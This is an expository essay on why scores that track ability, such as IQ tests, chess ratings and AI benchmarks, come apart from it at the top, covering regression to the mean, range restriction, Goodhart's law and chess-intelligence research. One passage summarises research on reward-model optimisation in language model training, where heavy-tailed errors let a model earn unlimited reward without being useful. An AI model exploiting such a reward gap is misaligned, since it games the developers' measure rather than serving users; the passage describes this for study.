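# How IQ tests, chess ratings and AI benchmarks come apart from general ability at the top

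## Why a measure that tracks ability picks out the wrong people at the top

General ability is whatever makes a person or a system good at a wide range of mental tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Nobody can measure it directly, so psychologists give people many different tests and look at how the scores relate. Since the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks across subjects in 1904, they have repeatedly found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Scores on tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, mental rotation and memory for digits all correlate positively, a pattern known as the positive manifold. The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of what these tests have in common. It summarizes the correlations. Whether a single thing in the brain causes them is disputed, but the arithmetic below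 doesn't depend on the answer.

Test makers design IQ tests to track general intelligence, or g. A chess rating tracks strength at chess, and an AI benchmark tracks success on a fixed set of problems, but people often read these scores too as signs of something broader. All three are then used as proxies, scores that stand in for something nobody can measure directly. How good a proxy is depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. A chess rating is an excellent measure of chess strength, but its validity as a measure of general ability is much more doubtful.

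A measure can track ability well across a population and still pick out the wrong person at the very top. Sometimes this happens because the measure stops working at high scores, or because people have trained or selected for the score. But it also happens for purely statistical reasons, even when the measure works well over its whole range and nobody has tried to game it.

### What a high score predicts

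Take two measures, X and Y, say a test score and the ability behind it. Put both on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of distance from the average, is 1. Suppose both follow the normal bell curve, jointly, with correlation r. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variance in one measure that the other explains. Then Y always breaks up as

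Y = rX + √(1 − r²) · Z,

where Z is everything that affects Y and has nothing to do with X, itself a bell curve with average 0 and SD 1. Among people whose score is exactly x, the Z part averages zero. So their expected Y is r times x, and their actual values scatter around that point with an SD of √(1 − r²).

When X and Y correlate at r = 0.5, people who score +4 SD on X average only +2 SD on Y. On an IQ scale with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, those scores are 160 and 130. About 1% of these people also reach +4 SD on Y. This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described in the 1880s using the heights of parents and their children. It happens because many people in the +4 SD group owe part of their score to causes that don't affect Y, not because anyone got worse. Likewise, people at +4 SD on Y average only +2 SD on X.

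The gap between the score and the expected ability is (1 − r)x, so it widens steadily as the score rises. If r is 0.5, the gap is half an SD at +1 SD, which is easy to overlook, and two SDs at +4 SD.

### Lewis's ellipse, and the crowd just below the top

Gregory Lewis gave the phenomenon its popular name in *Why the tails come apart* (2014), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Lewis noted that the fastest servers in tennis are good players but not the very best, and that the very richest people tend to be clever but not the very cleverest. The essay explains the pattern geometrically. A scatter plot of two correlated measures fills out a tilted ellipse, which has no sharp corner at the upper right, so its rightmost point is not its highest. This agrees with the formula, since for standardised normal measures the rightmost point of the ellipse sits at a height of exactly r times its horizontal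 distance from the centre. Lewis thought that trade-offs were also common, since a player who works on the serve might neglect the rest of the game, but doubted that they could account for a pattern this widespread.

Lewis also gave a toy model that explains the bulge. In it, wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which count equally and are independent of each other. Someone at +4 SD in intelligence gets a large boost to wealth but will probably be about average in conscientiousness. So few people are at +4 SD that hardly any of them will be exceptional in both. Far more people are at +3 SD, around 500 for every 10 at +4 SD by Lewis's estimate. About eleven of those 500 should reach +2 SD in conscientiousness, which makes them richer than someone at +4 SD in intelligence with average conscientiousness.

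The most conscientious of the ten people in the +4 group is on average about 1.5 SD above the mean in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of the 500 in the +3 group is about 3.0 SD above it. The highest total of intelligence and conscientiousness is therefore around 5.5 in the +4 group and 6.0 in the +3 group. The average member of the +4 group is richer, but the richest person probably comes from the +3 group because it has so many more people.

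Two measures do diverge at the top, but by less than Lewis's essay claims, because its geometric version contains an error. Lewis treats each measure as a vector and states that the cosine of the angle between the two equals R-squared, the share of variance explained, when it actually equals r, the correlation. By Lewis's formula, an R-squared of 0.5 means an angle of sixty degrees, so +4 SD on one measure predicts +2 SD on the other. That prediction is right for r = 0.5, where the measure explains only a quarter of the variance. When R-squared is 0.5, r is about 0.71, the angle is forty-five degrees and the prediction is +2.83 SD. About one person in 44 reaches +2 SD, while about one in 430 reaches +2.83. In the toy model, where intelligence explains exactly half the variance, a person at +4 SD in intelligence has an expected total of 4 on a scale whose SD is √2, which is also 2.83 SD.

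### The odds of topping both lists

If X and Y are normal variables with correlation r, and there are only two people, the one who scores higher on X also scores higher on Y with probability exactly 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. When r = 0.5, this happens two times in three. The same person comes first on both whenever the difference between the two people's X scores has the same sign as the difference between their Y scores, and these differences also correlate at r.

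With many people, there is no simple exact formula for the chance that the same person tops both lists, but we know how fast it shrinks as the number of people grows. To top both lists among n people, someone has to be roughly a one-in-n case on both measures at once. Ledford and Tawn worked out how rare that is in 1996. *Exceedance-based nonlinear regression of tail dependence* (2018) gives their result, which is that the probability for any one person shrinks like n^(−2/(1+r)), apart from a constant and a slowly changing logarithm. Since any of the n people could top both lists, the chance that someone does is roughly n times as large, so it falls roughly as n^(−(1−r)/(1+r)).

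| Correlation r | Expected Y at X = +4 SD | Spread around it | Chance that the higher of two people on X is also higher on Y | Chance of topping both lists falls roughly as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +1.0 SD | 0.97 SD | 58% | n^(−0.60) |
| 0.50 | +2.0 SD | 0.87 SD | 67% | n^(−0.33) |
| 0.71 | +2.83 SD | 0.71 SD | 75% | n^(−0.17) |
| 0.90 | +3.6 SD | 0.44 SD | 86% | n^(−0.05) |

The chance that the same person comes top on both measures falls more slowly with group size than many accounts suggest. Gwern Branwen writes in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* that this chance approaches 1/n, as if the measures were unrelated, and that the help from the correlation fades as n grows. The simulations on the same page don't support this. At r = 0.25, the chance is 0.179 among ten people and 0.111 among twenty, whereas a 1/n rule would have halved it to 0.09. The power law with its logarithm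 predicts a fall by a factor of 0.63, and the simulated factor is 0.62. The help from the correlation grows relative to luck, from 1.16 times the chance by luck alone with two people to 2.2 times with twenty. The two measures do become independent at the extremes in a technical sense, because the chance of the same person coming top on both goes to zero, but it falls much more slowly than it would by luck.

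The chance that the top scorer also has the highest ability falls as the group grows. With a correlation of r = 0.5 between score and ability, the full formula gives a chance of roughly 5% among a thousand people and roughly 0.4% among a million. Larger groups need a stronger correlation to keep the chance at 50%. In Gwern's simulations, that takes a correlation of 0.78 in a group of ten and 0.91 in a group of a hundred.

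These rates apply to the normal distribution. Under some other joint distributions, such as the bivariate Student's t, extreme values tend to occur together, and as the group grows, the chance that the same person ranks first on both variables levels off above zero.

### Why the top scorer is still the best bet

High scores are still useful evidence of ability. In the normal model, expected ability rises in a straight line with the score. The top scorer has the highest expected ability and is also the person most likely to be the ablest. Even if the top scorer among a thousand people has only a 5% chance of being the ablest, everyone else's chance is lower. Lewis similarly argues that, knowing nothing else about two basketball players, one should bet on the one who is 6′11″ over the one who is 6′4″.

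The best of a hundred people on some ability is on average about 2.5 SD above the mean. The top scorer among them on a proxy that correlates with that ability at r = 0.5 is on average half as far above the mean, about 1.25 SD. Choosing by the proxy therefore gains about 1.25 SD over choosing at random.

Gwern points out that in a large enough group, the best person at A won't be the best at B at any correlation short of 1, even 0.9999. People often take this mismatch as evidence that A can't matter much for B, but it isn't. Height isn't overrated just because the tallest player isn't the best one. Similarly, if the world's strongest chess player doesn't have the world's highest IQ, we learn almost nothing from that alone about whether intelligence helps at chess.

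This assumes that the same r and the same spread apply to everyone in the comparison. If one candidate's score comes from a reliable test and another's from a noisy one, the noisy score should shrink further towards the average, which can reverse the candidates' order.

### Correlations inside a select group

Most people who study experts or compare leading AI systems see only a narrow band at the top of the population. The correlation between a measure and ability inside that band can be very different from the correlation outside it.

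Suppose a university admits people on X alone, so that the SD of X among those admitted shrinks to a fraction u of what it was. The relation between X and Y hasn't changed: each extra SD of X, on the old scale, still adds r to the expected Y, and the scatter around that expectation is still √(1 − r²). But X now contributes less to the differences in Y, because X itself differs less. The variance of Y in the group is r²u² + 1 − r², and the correlation becomes

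r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

This effect is called range restriction. If the university takes the top tenth on X, u is about 0.41, and a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.23. If it takes the top hundredth, u is about 0.31 and the correlation falls to 0.18. X then explains about 3% of the variance in Y instead of 25%, even though the underlying relationship between X and Y hasn't changed. In a group more varied than the reference population, u is above 1 and the correlation rises.

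*Right-Tail Range Restriction*, an article in the *Journal of Expertise*, describes how the weak link between cognitive ability and skilled performance led some researchers, including Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), to conclude that ability plays no role in becoming an expert. Critics have since replied that a sample of experts leaves out much of the general population, and therefore much of the variation in ability. Some of them want studies to cover the whole range of skill. The formula gives the critics some support, because a correlation near 0.2 among experts is compatible with one of 0.5 in the population.

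Selection on X alone can shrink a correlation but can't reverse it. A reversal requires selection that depends on both measures. This effect is called Berkson's paradox, after the American statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital records in 1946. The data scientist Allen Downey gives a familiar example in *Berkson Goes to College*. In the general population, scores on two standardised tests rise together. An elite university admits students partly on those scores, and among its students the correlation is negative, so someone above average on one test is probably below average on the other. This happens because students weak on both would not have been admitted, and very few people are outstanding on both.

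Even mild selection can nearly eliminate the correlation between X and Y, and stronger selection can make it negative. Two measures correlate positively exactly when their total, X + Y, varies more than their difference, X − Y. At r = 0.5, the total has a variance of 3 and the difference a variance of 1. Selecting people on the total reduces its variance but doesn't change the variance of the difference, because the two are independent. Among the top half of people, the total's variance is about 1.1 and the correlation is 0.04. The correlation falls to −0.33 in the top tenth and −0.55 in the top hundredth.

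*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews data on 34,839 international top performers in science, music, sport and chess. It reports that the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the later adult top ten are nearly 90% different people, and that among the highest-performing adults, peak performance correlates negatively with early performance. In sport, 82% of international-level juniors never reach that level as adults, and 72% of international-level adults hadn't reached it as juniors.

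The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks that early promise counts for next to nothing. The two figures from sport imply that 88% of the athletes who belonged to either group were "different people", meaning that they belonged to only one. In a large population where early and adult performance correlated at 0.8, a very strong relation, only about 19% of the top one in ten thousand at one age would also be in the top one in ten thousand at the other. On the same count, about 90% would be different people. Tail divergence alone therefore produces turnover on this scale, even when early performance predicts adult performance very well.

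The negative correlation is harder to dismiss, because selection on adult success alone would only have weakened a positive one. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint that uses simulations and longitudinal data from chess and athletics, argues that selection can still produce such reversals, and that the result depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly the elite is defined. This seems plausible for apparent trade-offs between routes to the top, such as fast early progress and broad early practice. Either can get a person into the sample, so the two will tend to be negatively correlated among the people in it. Güllich and colleagues read the same patterns as evidence that world-class performance develops differently from youthful excellence. That may also be true, but data on elites alone can't show whether it is.

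### Four ways a proxy loses its goal

The discussion so far has assumed that people only read the scores. The link between a proxy and its goal can weaken further once people select on the proxy or aim at it. This is called a Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In what follows, G is the goal and M is the metric, the score that stands in for it.

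- Regressional Goodhart: M = G + noise. Choosing high values of M also chooses high values of the noise, so G comes out lower than M suggests. This is tail divergence under another name, and the paper calls it the most fundamental of the four because no inexact measure can avoid it.
- Extremal Goodhart: G = M + x while M is below some value a, and G = M + y above it. People learned the relation in the ordinary range and then selected cases from outside it. The paper's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for. A milder form occurs when a simple formula fits the ordinary range only because the terms it leaves out are small there.
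- Causal Goodhart: someone sets M directly, or changes something that feeds into it. Suppose two school tests correlate, partly because both reward skill at taking tests. A teacher who drills every pupil in that skill may raise both sets of marks, but has also removed part of what connected them, so each test now predicts the other less well.
- Adversarial Goodhart: the goal of some other agent changes from G′ to G′ + M, because someone rewards that agent on M. The agent then looks for its own way to raise M. The standard story, which may not be true, is of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

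The regressional kind occurs wherever a score measures ability imperfectly, even if no one has done anything wrong. A test that runs out of hard questions is an extremal case, since above a certain level more ability no longer brings a higher score. Coaching and cheating belong with the causal and adversarial kinds. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that several kinds often act at once. A surprising result at the top of a ranking rarely shows by itself which kind is at work.

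### When the errors have heavy tails

The comforting result about the top scorer depends on how fast the bell curve drops. Extreme errors are so rare in a normal distribution that a very high score almost has to contain a good deal of real ability. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 essay on LessWrong, examines what happens without that assumption. It uses the regressional model, in which the measured score U is the sum of a true value V and an independent error X, and someone selects for high U.

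When both parts are normal, values become rarer very quickly as they get more extreme. Of all cases at least 4 SD above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least 5 SD above it. A very high total is therefore most likely to come from a moderately large amount of each part, and selecting harder on U keeps raising V. With a heavy-tailed error, huge errors are still rare, but even larger ones are not much rarer, so an enormous total most likely comes from a single enormous error and an ordinary V. The essay shows that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the expected V among the selected cases first rises with the threshold, then falls back towards the average, so that in the limit selection achieves nothing. This can't happen if the error's tail is lighter than an exponential curve. In that case, as long as V itself has no upper limit, stricter selection can raise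 the expected V as high as one likes, although part of the gain in U is still error.

A small made-up example gives a feel for it. Let ability have an SD of 1, and let the test add an ordinary normal error with an SD of 0.5. Now let one person in ten thousand, at random, receive 10 extra points through a clerical mistake. Among people who score above 3, about 97% got there honestly, and their average ability is a respectable +2.6 SD. Among people who score above 5, about 96% are clerical mistakes, and the average ability is +0.16 SD. Raising the bar from 3 to 5 has thrown away nearly everything. (With a mistake of fixed size, ability would begin to count again well above 10. A truly heavy tail always has a bigger mistake in reserve.)

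Lucky guesses and poor sleep are among the many small disturbances that add up in a test score, and they should produce errors that are close to normally distributed. A leaked answer key affects few people but changes their scores enormously. If a test has errors of this second kind, selecting only the very highest scores will mostly pick out people who benefited from them.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges the model's main limits. Optimising for a score isn't the same as drawing many cases and keeping the highest, and the error usually isn't independent of the true value. Independence guarantees that the selected case is, on average, no worse than a random one. Without it, the selected case can be worse than random even when the evaluator is unbiased. A review below the essay makes the strongest objection to assuming independence. Smiling faces are ordinarily a fair sign of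 happy people, but they would mean nothing in a world full of artificial smiling faces, and independent random noise describes that failure poorly. The reviewer is describing extremal Goodhart, and the criticism seems right. The theorem covers only regressional Goodhart, though it shows that even this kind can be catastrophic for some error distributions.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, applies the analysis to the training of language models. Developers commonly train a language model to score well on a reward model, a second system that has learned to predict which answers people prefer, and add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. The paper proves that this penalty gives no protection when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because some ways of behaving earn unlimited reward but are no more useful than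 the original model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty far enough makes the best-scoring behaviour as useful as one likes. The researchers measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with the light-tailed case.

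## Chess ratings and IQ among human players

Chess ratings and general intelligence are related, but the best overall estimate of the correlation is only about 0.24. Many people take a high rating as a sign of a powerful general intellect because both players start with the same pieces and there are no dice or hidden cards, so the result depends on how well they think. The correlation looks smaller still among strong players, and psychologists disagree about why. Experts may stop relying on general ability, or the link may only look weak because everyone in the sample is good at chess.

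### What a chess rating measures

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-born American physicist, devised the rating system that the International Chess Federation (FIDE) has used since 1971. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result of a game between them. In the form most people now use, a player rated A who meets a player rated B has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

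where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players expect half a point each. A player who is 200 points ahead expects 0.76 of a point, and one who is 400 points ahead expects 0.91. After the game, the rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score).

The federation chooses the constant K. If K is 20, a player rated 1800 gains about 15 points by beating a player rated 2000 and drops about 5 by losing.

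*Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) describes a 200-point rating lead as a 75.8% chance of winning. This common description is slightly wrong, because the figure is an expected score, which counts each draw as half a win. Strong players draw often, so the favourite may win far fewer than three games in four.

Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change any predictions. The scale also has no ceiling, unlike a written test with a limited number of questions. A player's rating keeps rising as long as the player scores better than the formula predicts. A beginner might have 800 points or fewer and an average tournament player about 1500. Experts start at around 2000, and grandmasters generally have 2500 or more.

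Psychologists chose chess to study skill partly because of this objective measure. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, add that the game is complex and purely intellectual, and repeat an old description of it as the fruit fly of research on expertise. National federations also keep records of their members from the time they start to compete, while most professions have no comparable record of how good each person was at different ages.

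### How closely chess skill follows intelligence

Burgoyne and colleagues combined 19 studies in the first meta-analysis of how cognitive ability relates to chess skill. The studies covered 26 separate samples and 1,779 people, and reported 82 correlations. The largest group of results concerned fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which psychologists often test by asking people to complete a pattern of shapes. Fluid reasoning correlated with chess skill at 0.24, so it explained about 6% of the variance in skill. The correlations for short-term memory (0.25), processing speed (0.24) and acquired knowledge (0.22) were almost the same.

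| Measure of ability | Players | Correlation with chess skill | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | All | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Fluid reasoning | Unranked | 0.32 | 0.27 to 0.38 |
| Fluid reasoning | Ranked | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| Fluid reasoning | Under 18 on average | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.38 |
| Fluid reasoning | Adults | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.22 |
| Fluid reasoning | Average rating of 2000 or more | −0.10 | −0.34 to 0.14 |
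| Numerical ability | All | 0.35 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Verbal ability | All | 0.19 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Visuospatial ability | All | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| Full-scale IQ | All | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.38 |

These figures are from the 2016 paper. In a corrigendum, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018) revised how they adjusted for several measures taken from the same players.

For the correlation between full-scale IQ and chess skill, 0.24 is a better guess than the near-zero average in the last row of the table. That average rests on only six correlations, and one of them, from a group of 23 very strong child players, was −0.51. Without that one, the average rises to 0.24, the same as for fluid reasoning. The last row is therefore weak evidence that IQ tests in particular fail to predict chess skill.

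Chess players as a group score well above average on IQ tests, with a mean full-scale IQ of 120.5 in the five studies that reported it. Part of this excess probably comes from old norms, since average scores on a given test have tended to rise over the years. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports a smaller gap in a direct comparison with people who don't play, about half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points. The standard deviation in the five studies was 14.8 points, practically the same as the general population's 15, so chess players seem to differ from one another in intelligence about as much as everyone else does.

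The evidence looks far more contradictory study by study than it does on average. In 1927 Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik tested eight of the best grandmasters of the time. According to *Intelligence and chess* (Gobet and Campitelli, 2002), the grandmasters did no better than a control group in general intelligence or visuospatial memory, except when the material to remember closely resembled chess. The average IQ of eight people has a standard error of about 5 points, so an experiment of this size would miss a true advantage of 7.5 points about seven times in ten. It could rule out grandmasters being far above everyone else in general intelligence, but little more, though people still cite the result as a sign that chess genius is separate from general intelligence.

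In a larger comparison with the opposite result, Doll and Mayr (1987) gave an intelligence test to 27 chess masters and 88 people who didn't play, and the masters scored higher on general intelligence. *Planning abilities and chess* (Unterrainer, Kaller and colleagues, 2006) found no difference in fluid intelligence between 25 players and 25 non-players, but the two groups were matched for education, which would hide part of any difference in intelligence.

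Roland Grabner, Aljoscha Neubauer and Elsbeth Stern tested a sample of Austrian adults that has been cited both as evidence of a link between IQ and chess rating and as a failure to find one. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.35, which comes from the full pool of 90 tournament players. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2007), in *Does chess need intelligence?*, cite the same team for failing to find a significant correlation. Both citations are accurate, because they refer to different papers. Grabner, Neubauer and Stern (2006), in *Superior performance and neural efficiency*, used only 47 men from that pool, whose brain activity they recorded, and found a correlation of 0.22 with a p-value of 0.14. With 47 people, the 95% interval around 0.22 runs from about −0.07 to 0.48. It includes both zero and 0.35, so the smaller study doesn't contradict the larger one.

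### Practice and intelligence in 57 children

The result of −0.51 comes from Bilalić and colleagues, who studied 57 children at chess clubs in four Oxfordshire schools. The children were nearly 11 on average and had played for about four years. Each took a 55-question chess test, with some questions about the rules and the rest puzzles, and four parts of a standard IQ test. The researchers estimated practice from interviews and from diaries the children kept for about half a year, and checked the interviews against parent questionnaires.

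Across the whole group, chess test scores correlated at 0.55 with IQ and at 0.90 with the logarithm of hours of practice. Age and sex together explained 43% of the variance in chess scores. Adding IQ raised this to 57%, and adding practice raised it to 86%. Once practice was in the model, the coefficient on IQ fell from 0.41 to 0.16, although it remained significant. The brighter children had also practised more, so much of the raw correlation with IQ ran through practice. (The 0.90 doesn't show that practice does nearly all the work either. Children who win tend to enjoy chess and play more of it, so success probably causes some of the practice.)

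The researchers then looked at 23 boys who regularly played in competitions. Their average IQ was 133, compared with 114 for the other children, and their average rating was 1603, which is very good for their age. Among these boys, IQ correlated with rating at −0.51, meaning that those with higher IQs tended to have lower ratings.

The reversal mostly doesn't appear on other measures. IQ correlated at −0.21 with the boys' scores on the chess test and at 0.05 with their memory for chess positions. It correlated at −0.10 with the time they took to move a knight along an awkward route, so boys with higher IQs tended to be slightly faster. In a group of 23, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. The safest reading is that the positive link disappeared and the strong negative one is specific to the ratings.

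Bilalić and colleagues attribute the negative result to practice. IQ and practice correlated at 0.44 in the whole group but at −0.44 among the 23 boys. This kind of reversal, known as Berkson's paradox, would be expected if children can reach competition standard through either quick learning or long hours. Practice correlated with rating at 0.69. When the researchers included practice in the model, the coefficient on IQ shrank from −0.46 to −0.18 and was no longer significant.

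This explanation is good but incomplete, because selection on chess skill alone can't turn a positive correlation negative. Something else about who entered competitions, or chance, must also have contributed. Perhaps some bright boys entered early because their parents or coaches encouraged them, while others had to be very good before anyone suggested competing. The study has no data on this.

The narrower range of IQ among the 23 boys doesn't explain much of the drop in correlation. The standard deviation of their IQs was 12 points, compared with 16.7 in the whole group. By the usual formula for range restriction, this difference would reduce a correlation of 0.55 to about 0.43. The boys' chess skill probably varied much less too, but the study doesn't report their skill and the other children's on a common scale that would show how much less.

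### Do experts outgrow general ability?

The Swedish psychologist Anders Ericsson thought that the link between intelligence and skill really does fade with practice. He argued that beginners must use general ability to reason through unfamiliar positions. Years of deliberate practice (focused work on one's weak points) then build knowledge and mental habits specific to the game, which gradually replace that general reasoning. Burgoyne and colleagues quote a 2007 article in which Ericsson and two co-authors denied any correlation between IQ and expert performance in chess, music, sport and medicine.

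An experiment by Chase and Simon, building on work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, makes this account plausible. They showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. According to Grabner and colleagues, a master placed about 16 of 25 pieces correctly, an intermediate player 8 and a beginner 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, each player placed only about three correctly, so the master didn't have an unusually large memory in general. The usual explanation is that masters have learned to recognise tens of thousands of familiar groups of pieces, and remember or respond to each group as a unit. Later experiments found that strong players have a small advantage even on random boards, but it is far smaller than their advantage on real ones.

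However, pattern recognition and reasoning can both matter, and intelligence may help players acquire a large store of patterns. David Hambrick, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, suggested a milder version of the idea to PsyPost (2016). He said a genius may become good at chess quickly while a person of average intelligence takes longer, but that enough practice may let the latter get round the limitation.

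Range restriction offers a different explanation, in which nothing about the use of intelligence changes. Ranked players have all passed a certain standard, so they differ less in skill than players in general. How much narrower would their spread have to be to explain the weaker link? Starting from the 0.32 found among unranked players, cutting the standard deviation of chess skill to 0.42 of its full size gives

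0.32 × 0.42 / √(1 − 0.32² + 0.32² × 0.42²) ≈ 0.14,

which is the correlation found among ranked players. At that level of restriction, no loss of reliance on intelligence is needed to account for the difference.

Whether the restriction was that severe depends on what counts as the full spread of ratings. Burgoyne and colleagues compare the average standard deviation in the ranked samples, 148 rating points, with 200. This is the wrong comparison, because in Elo's original model 200 describes how much one player's performance varies from game to game, although many papers have since treated it as the spread between players. Using 200 gives a ratio of 0.74, which would lower the correlation only from 0.32 to 0.24 and leave more than half of the drop unexplained.

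*Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* reports that ratings in the German national database, which includes everyone from beginners to grandmasters, have a standard deviation of 369 points. The ranked samples had only 40% of that spread. Range restriction alone would lower the correlation from 0.32 to 0.13, almost the same as the observed 0.14.

The match is not conclusive. Most of the unranked players were children, and nobody knows how widely their skill would have varied on the rating scale. The comparison also mixes the effect of being ranked with differences in age and in how skill was measured. All the adults in the fluid reasoning analysis were ranked, while most of the children were not. Researchers measured the ranked players by rating and nearly all the unranked ones by a chess test. That test was a set of timed puzzles, which resembles an IQ test more than a tournament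 does, so some of the 0.32 may reflect skill at taking tests. Among ranked players only, the correlation was 0.27 for young people and 0.11 for adults, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Burgoyne gave PsyPost a slightly different version of the range restriction argument. He suggested that strong players may all be fairly bright, just as professional basketball players are all tall. The evidence for this version is weaker, because players' IQs varied about as much as the general population's in the five studies that reported them, and the 47 Austrians' IQs ranged from 80 to 144. The narrow range of chess skill seems to lower the correlation more than the range of intelligence does.

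*Restricting range restricts conclusions* (Vaci, Gula and Bilalić, 2014) shows how badly a narrow range of skill can mislead by comparing the German chess database with FIDE's, each of which held about 120,000 players in 2008. FIDE at first recorded only players rated above 2200 and lowered the threshold in stages, so even its weakest players are about average. Only the best German players have ratings that overlap with those of the weakest FIDE players. In the FIDE data, players seem to start out strong at about age 10, improve slowly and decline fast. In the German data, they start as novices, improve steeply and decline more gently. A researcher who had only the FIDE data would misjudge how skill changes with age. The paper didn't look at IQ, but the same problem affects studies that recruit only strong players.

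If range restriction is responsible, an extra 100 rating points should go with the same average difference in IQ among strong players as among weak ones, whereas if Ericsson is right, that difference should shrink towards zero as ratings rise. A correlation of 0.32 across the full spread of German ratings would mean about 1.3 IQ points for every 100 rating points. The ranked samples' correlation of 0.14 implies about 1.4, if their IQs had the usual spread, and the result for the 47 Austrians also implies about 1.4. These are rough calculations from averages, but they show no sign of the link weakening over the range that most studies cover.

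Doll and Mayr's results also fit range restriction well. Their masters were more intelligent than people who didn't play, yet Bilalić and colleagues report that no ability reliably correlated with chess skill among the 27 masters themselves. The second result alone doesn't show that intelligence is irrelevant to mastery. The full Austrian sample, all adults with ratings from about 1300 to nearly 2400, had a correlation of 0.35, as high as the figure for unranked children, so being an adult with a ranking doesn't by itself remove the link between intelligence and chess skill.

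Grabner and colleagues also tested directly whether skill replaces intelligence. Their 47 players counted pieces, remembered positions, found checkmates and mentally rearranged lists of pieces. Stronger players were faster, and more intelligent players were faster by about the same amount. Intelligence correlated at 0.46 with the share of checkmates found, even though these were ordinary chess problems on which experts could use all their knowledge. The study found no significant evidence that intelligence mattered less to the speed of stronger players, but with only 47 people it could easily have missed a modest effect. Across the tasks, stronger but less intelligent players did about as well as weaker but more intelligent ones, so expertise could make up for lower intelligence, although intelligence still helped.

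The best evidence comes from following players over time. *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development* (Vaci, Edelsbrunner and colleagues, 2019) tracked chess players throughout their careers and found that, with the same amount of practice, the more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and declined less in old age. This is evidence against the idea that practice gradually replaces general ability, which would narrow the gap between more and less intelligent players as they practised. Intelligence and practice together explained about 47% of the variance, according to a passage of the paper that Inverse quotes. The University of Graz, where Grabner works, adds that numerical intelligence helped most but was no substitute for practice.

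Defenders of deliberate practice can reasonably reply that practice matters more than intelligence. *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (2020) cites an analysis, co-authored by Burgoyne and Hambrick, in which variables related to practice explained more than half of the variance in players' peak ratings, far more than intelligence explains in any of the large samples. But intelligence can still matter even if practice is the stronger cause, and it can affect both how much people practise and what they gain from it.

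Researchers also dispute what counts as deliberate practice. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (2020) points out that Ericsson rejected two studies of chess practice because they had no record of a teacher supervising it, yet cited them as evidence for deliberate practice in the same year. The theory is hard to test if the definition can change with the result.

Ericsson's strong claim that intelligence makes no difference to expert chess therefore looks wrong for most tournament players, but it remains open for the very best. In samples with an average rating of at least 2000, the correlation was −0.10, and its interval included both zero and the small positive value expected from range restriction.

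### The argument over Magnus Carlsen

*IQ and Magnus Carlsen, Leo Messi and the Decathlon*, a LessWrong post by ragintumbleweed (2017), compared IQ to a decathlon score, which adds up results from ten athletic events. The winner of a decathlon is an excellent all-round athlete, but nobody would use the score to find the next great footballer. Lionel Messi is great because of particular gifts, such as changing direction with the ball in a tight space. The post suggested that Magnus Carlsen, who became world chess champion in 2013, likewise owes his success to some narrow part of intelligence, and that other players surely have higher IQs. It concluded that IQ fails to predict who will reach the top of a field.

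Gwern Branwen replied, citing Lewis's essay, that a top player without a top IQ is to be expected whenever the correlation between chess skill and IQ is below 1. The mismatch is therefore not evidence about whether IQ is a single ability or several separate ones.

Gwern is right about this, and the correlations found in chess suggest that the mismatch between chess skill and IQ at the top should be large. If the correlation across all German players is 0.32, a grandmaster rated 2500, about 2.5 standard deviations above the average player in that database, should have an IQ about 12 points higher than that player's on average. Individual IQs would vary around that expectation with a standard deviation of about 14 points, so roughly one such grandmaster in five would have a lower IQ than the average club player. In a pool of 120,000 players, the best player would have only about one chance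 in a thousand of also having the highest IQ, which is enough to explain why Carlsen might not have it.

Gwern then claimed, mistakenly, that a variable with a correlation of at least 0.25 explains most of the variance, so no other variable can matter more. He took the square root of 0.25 to get 0.5, but the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.25 explains about 6%, and a variable needs a correlation of about 0.71 to explain half. Other variables can therefore matter more than IQ, and in chess at least one does. Among the Oxfordshire children, practice correlated with chess scores at 0.90 and IQ at 0.55.

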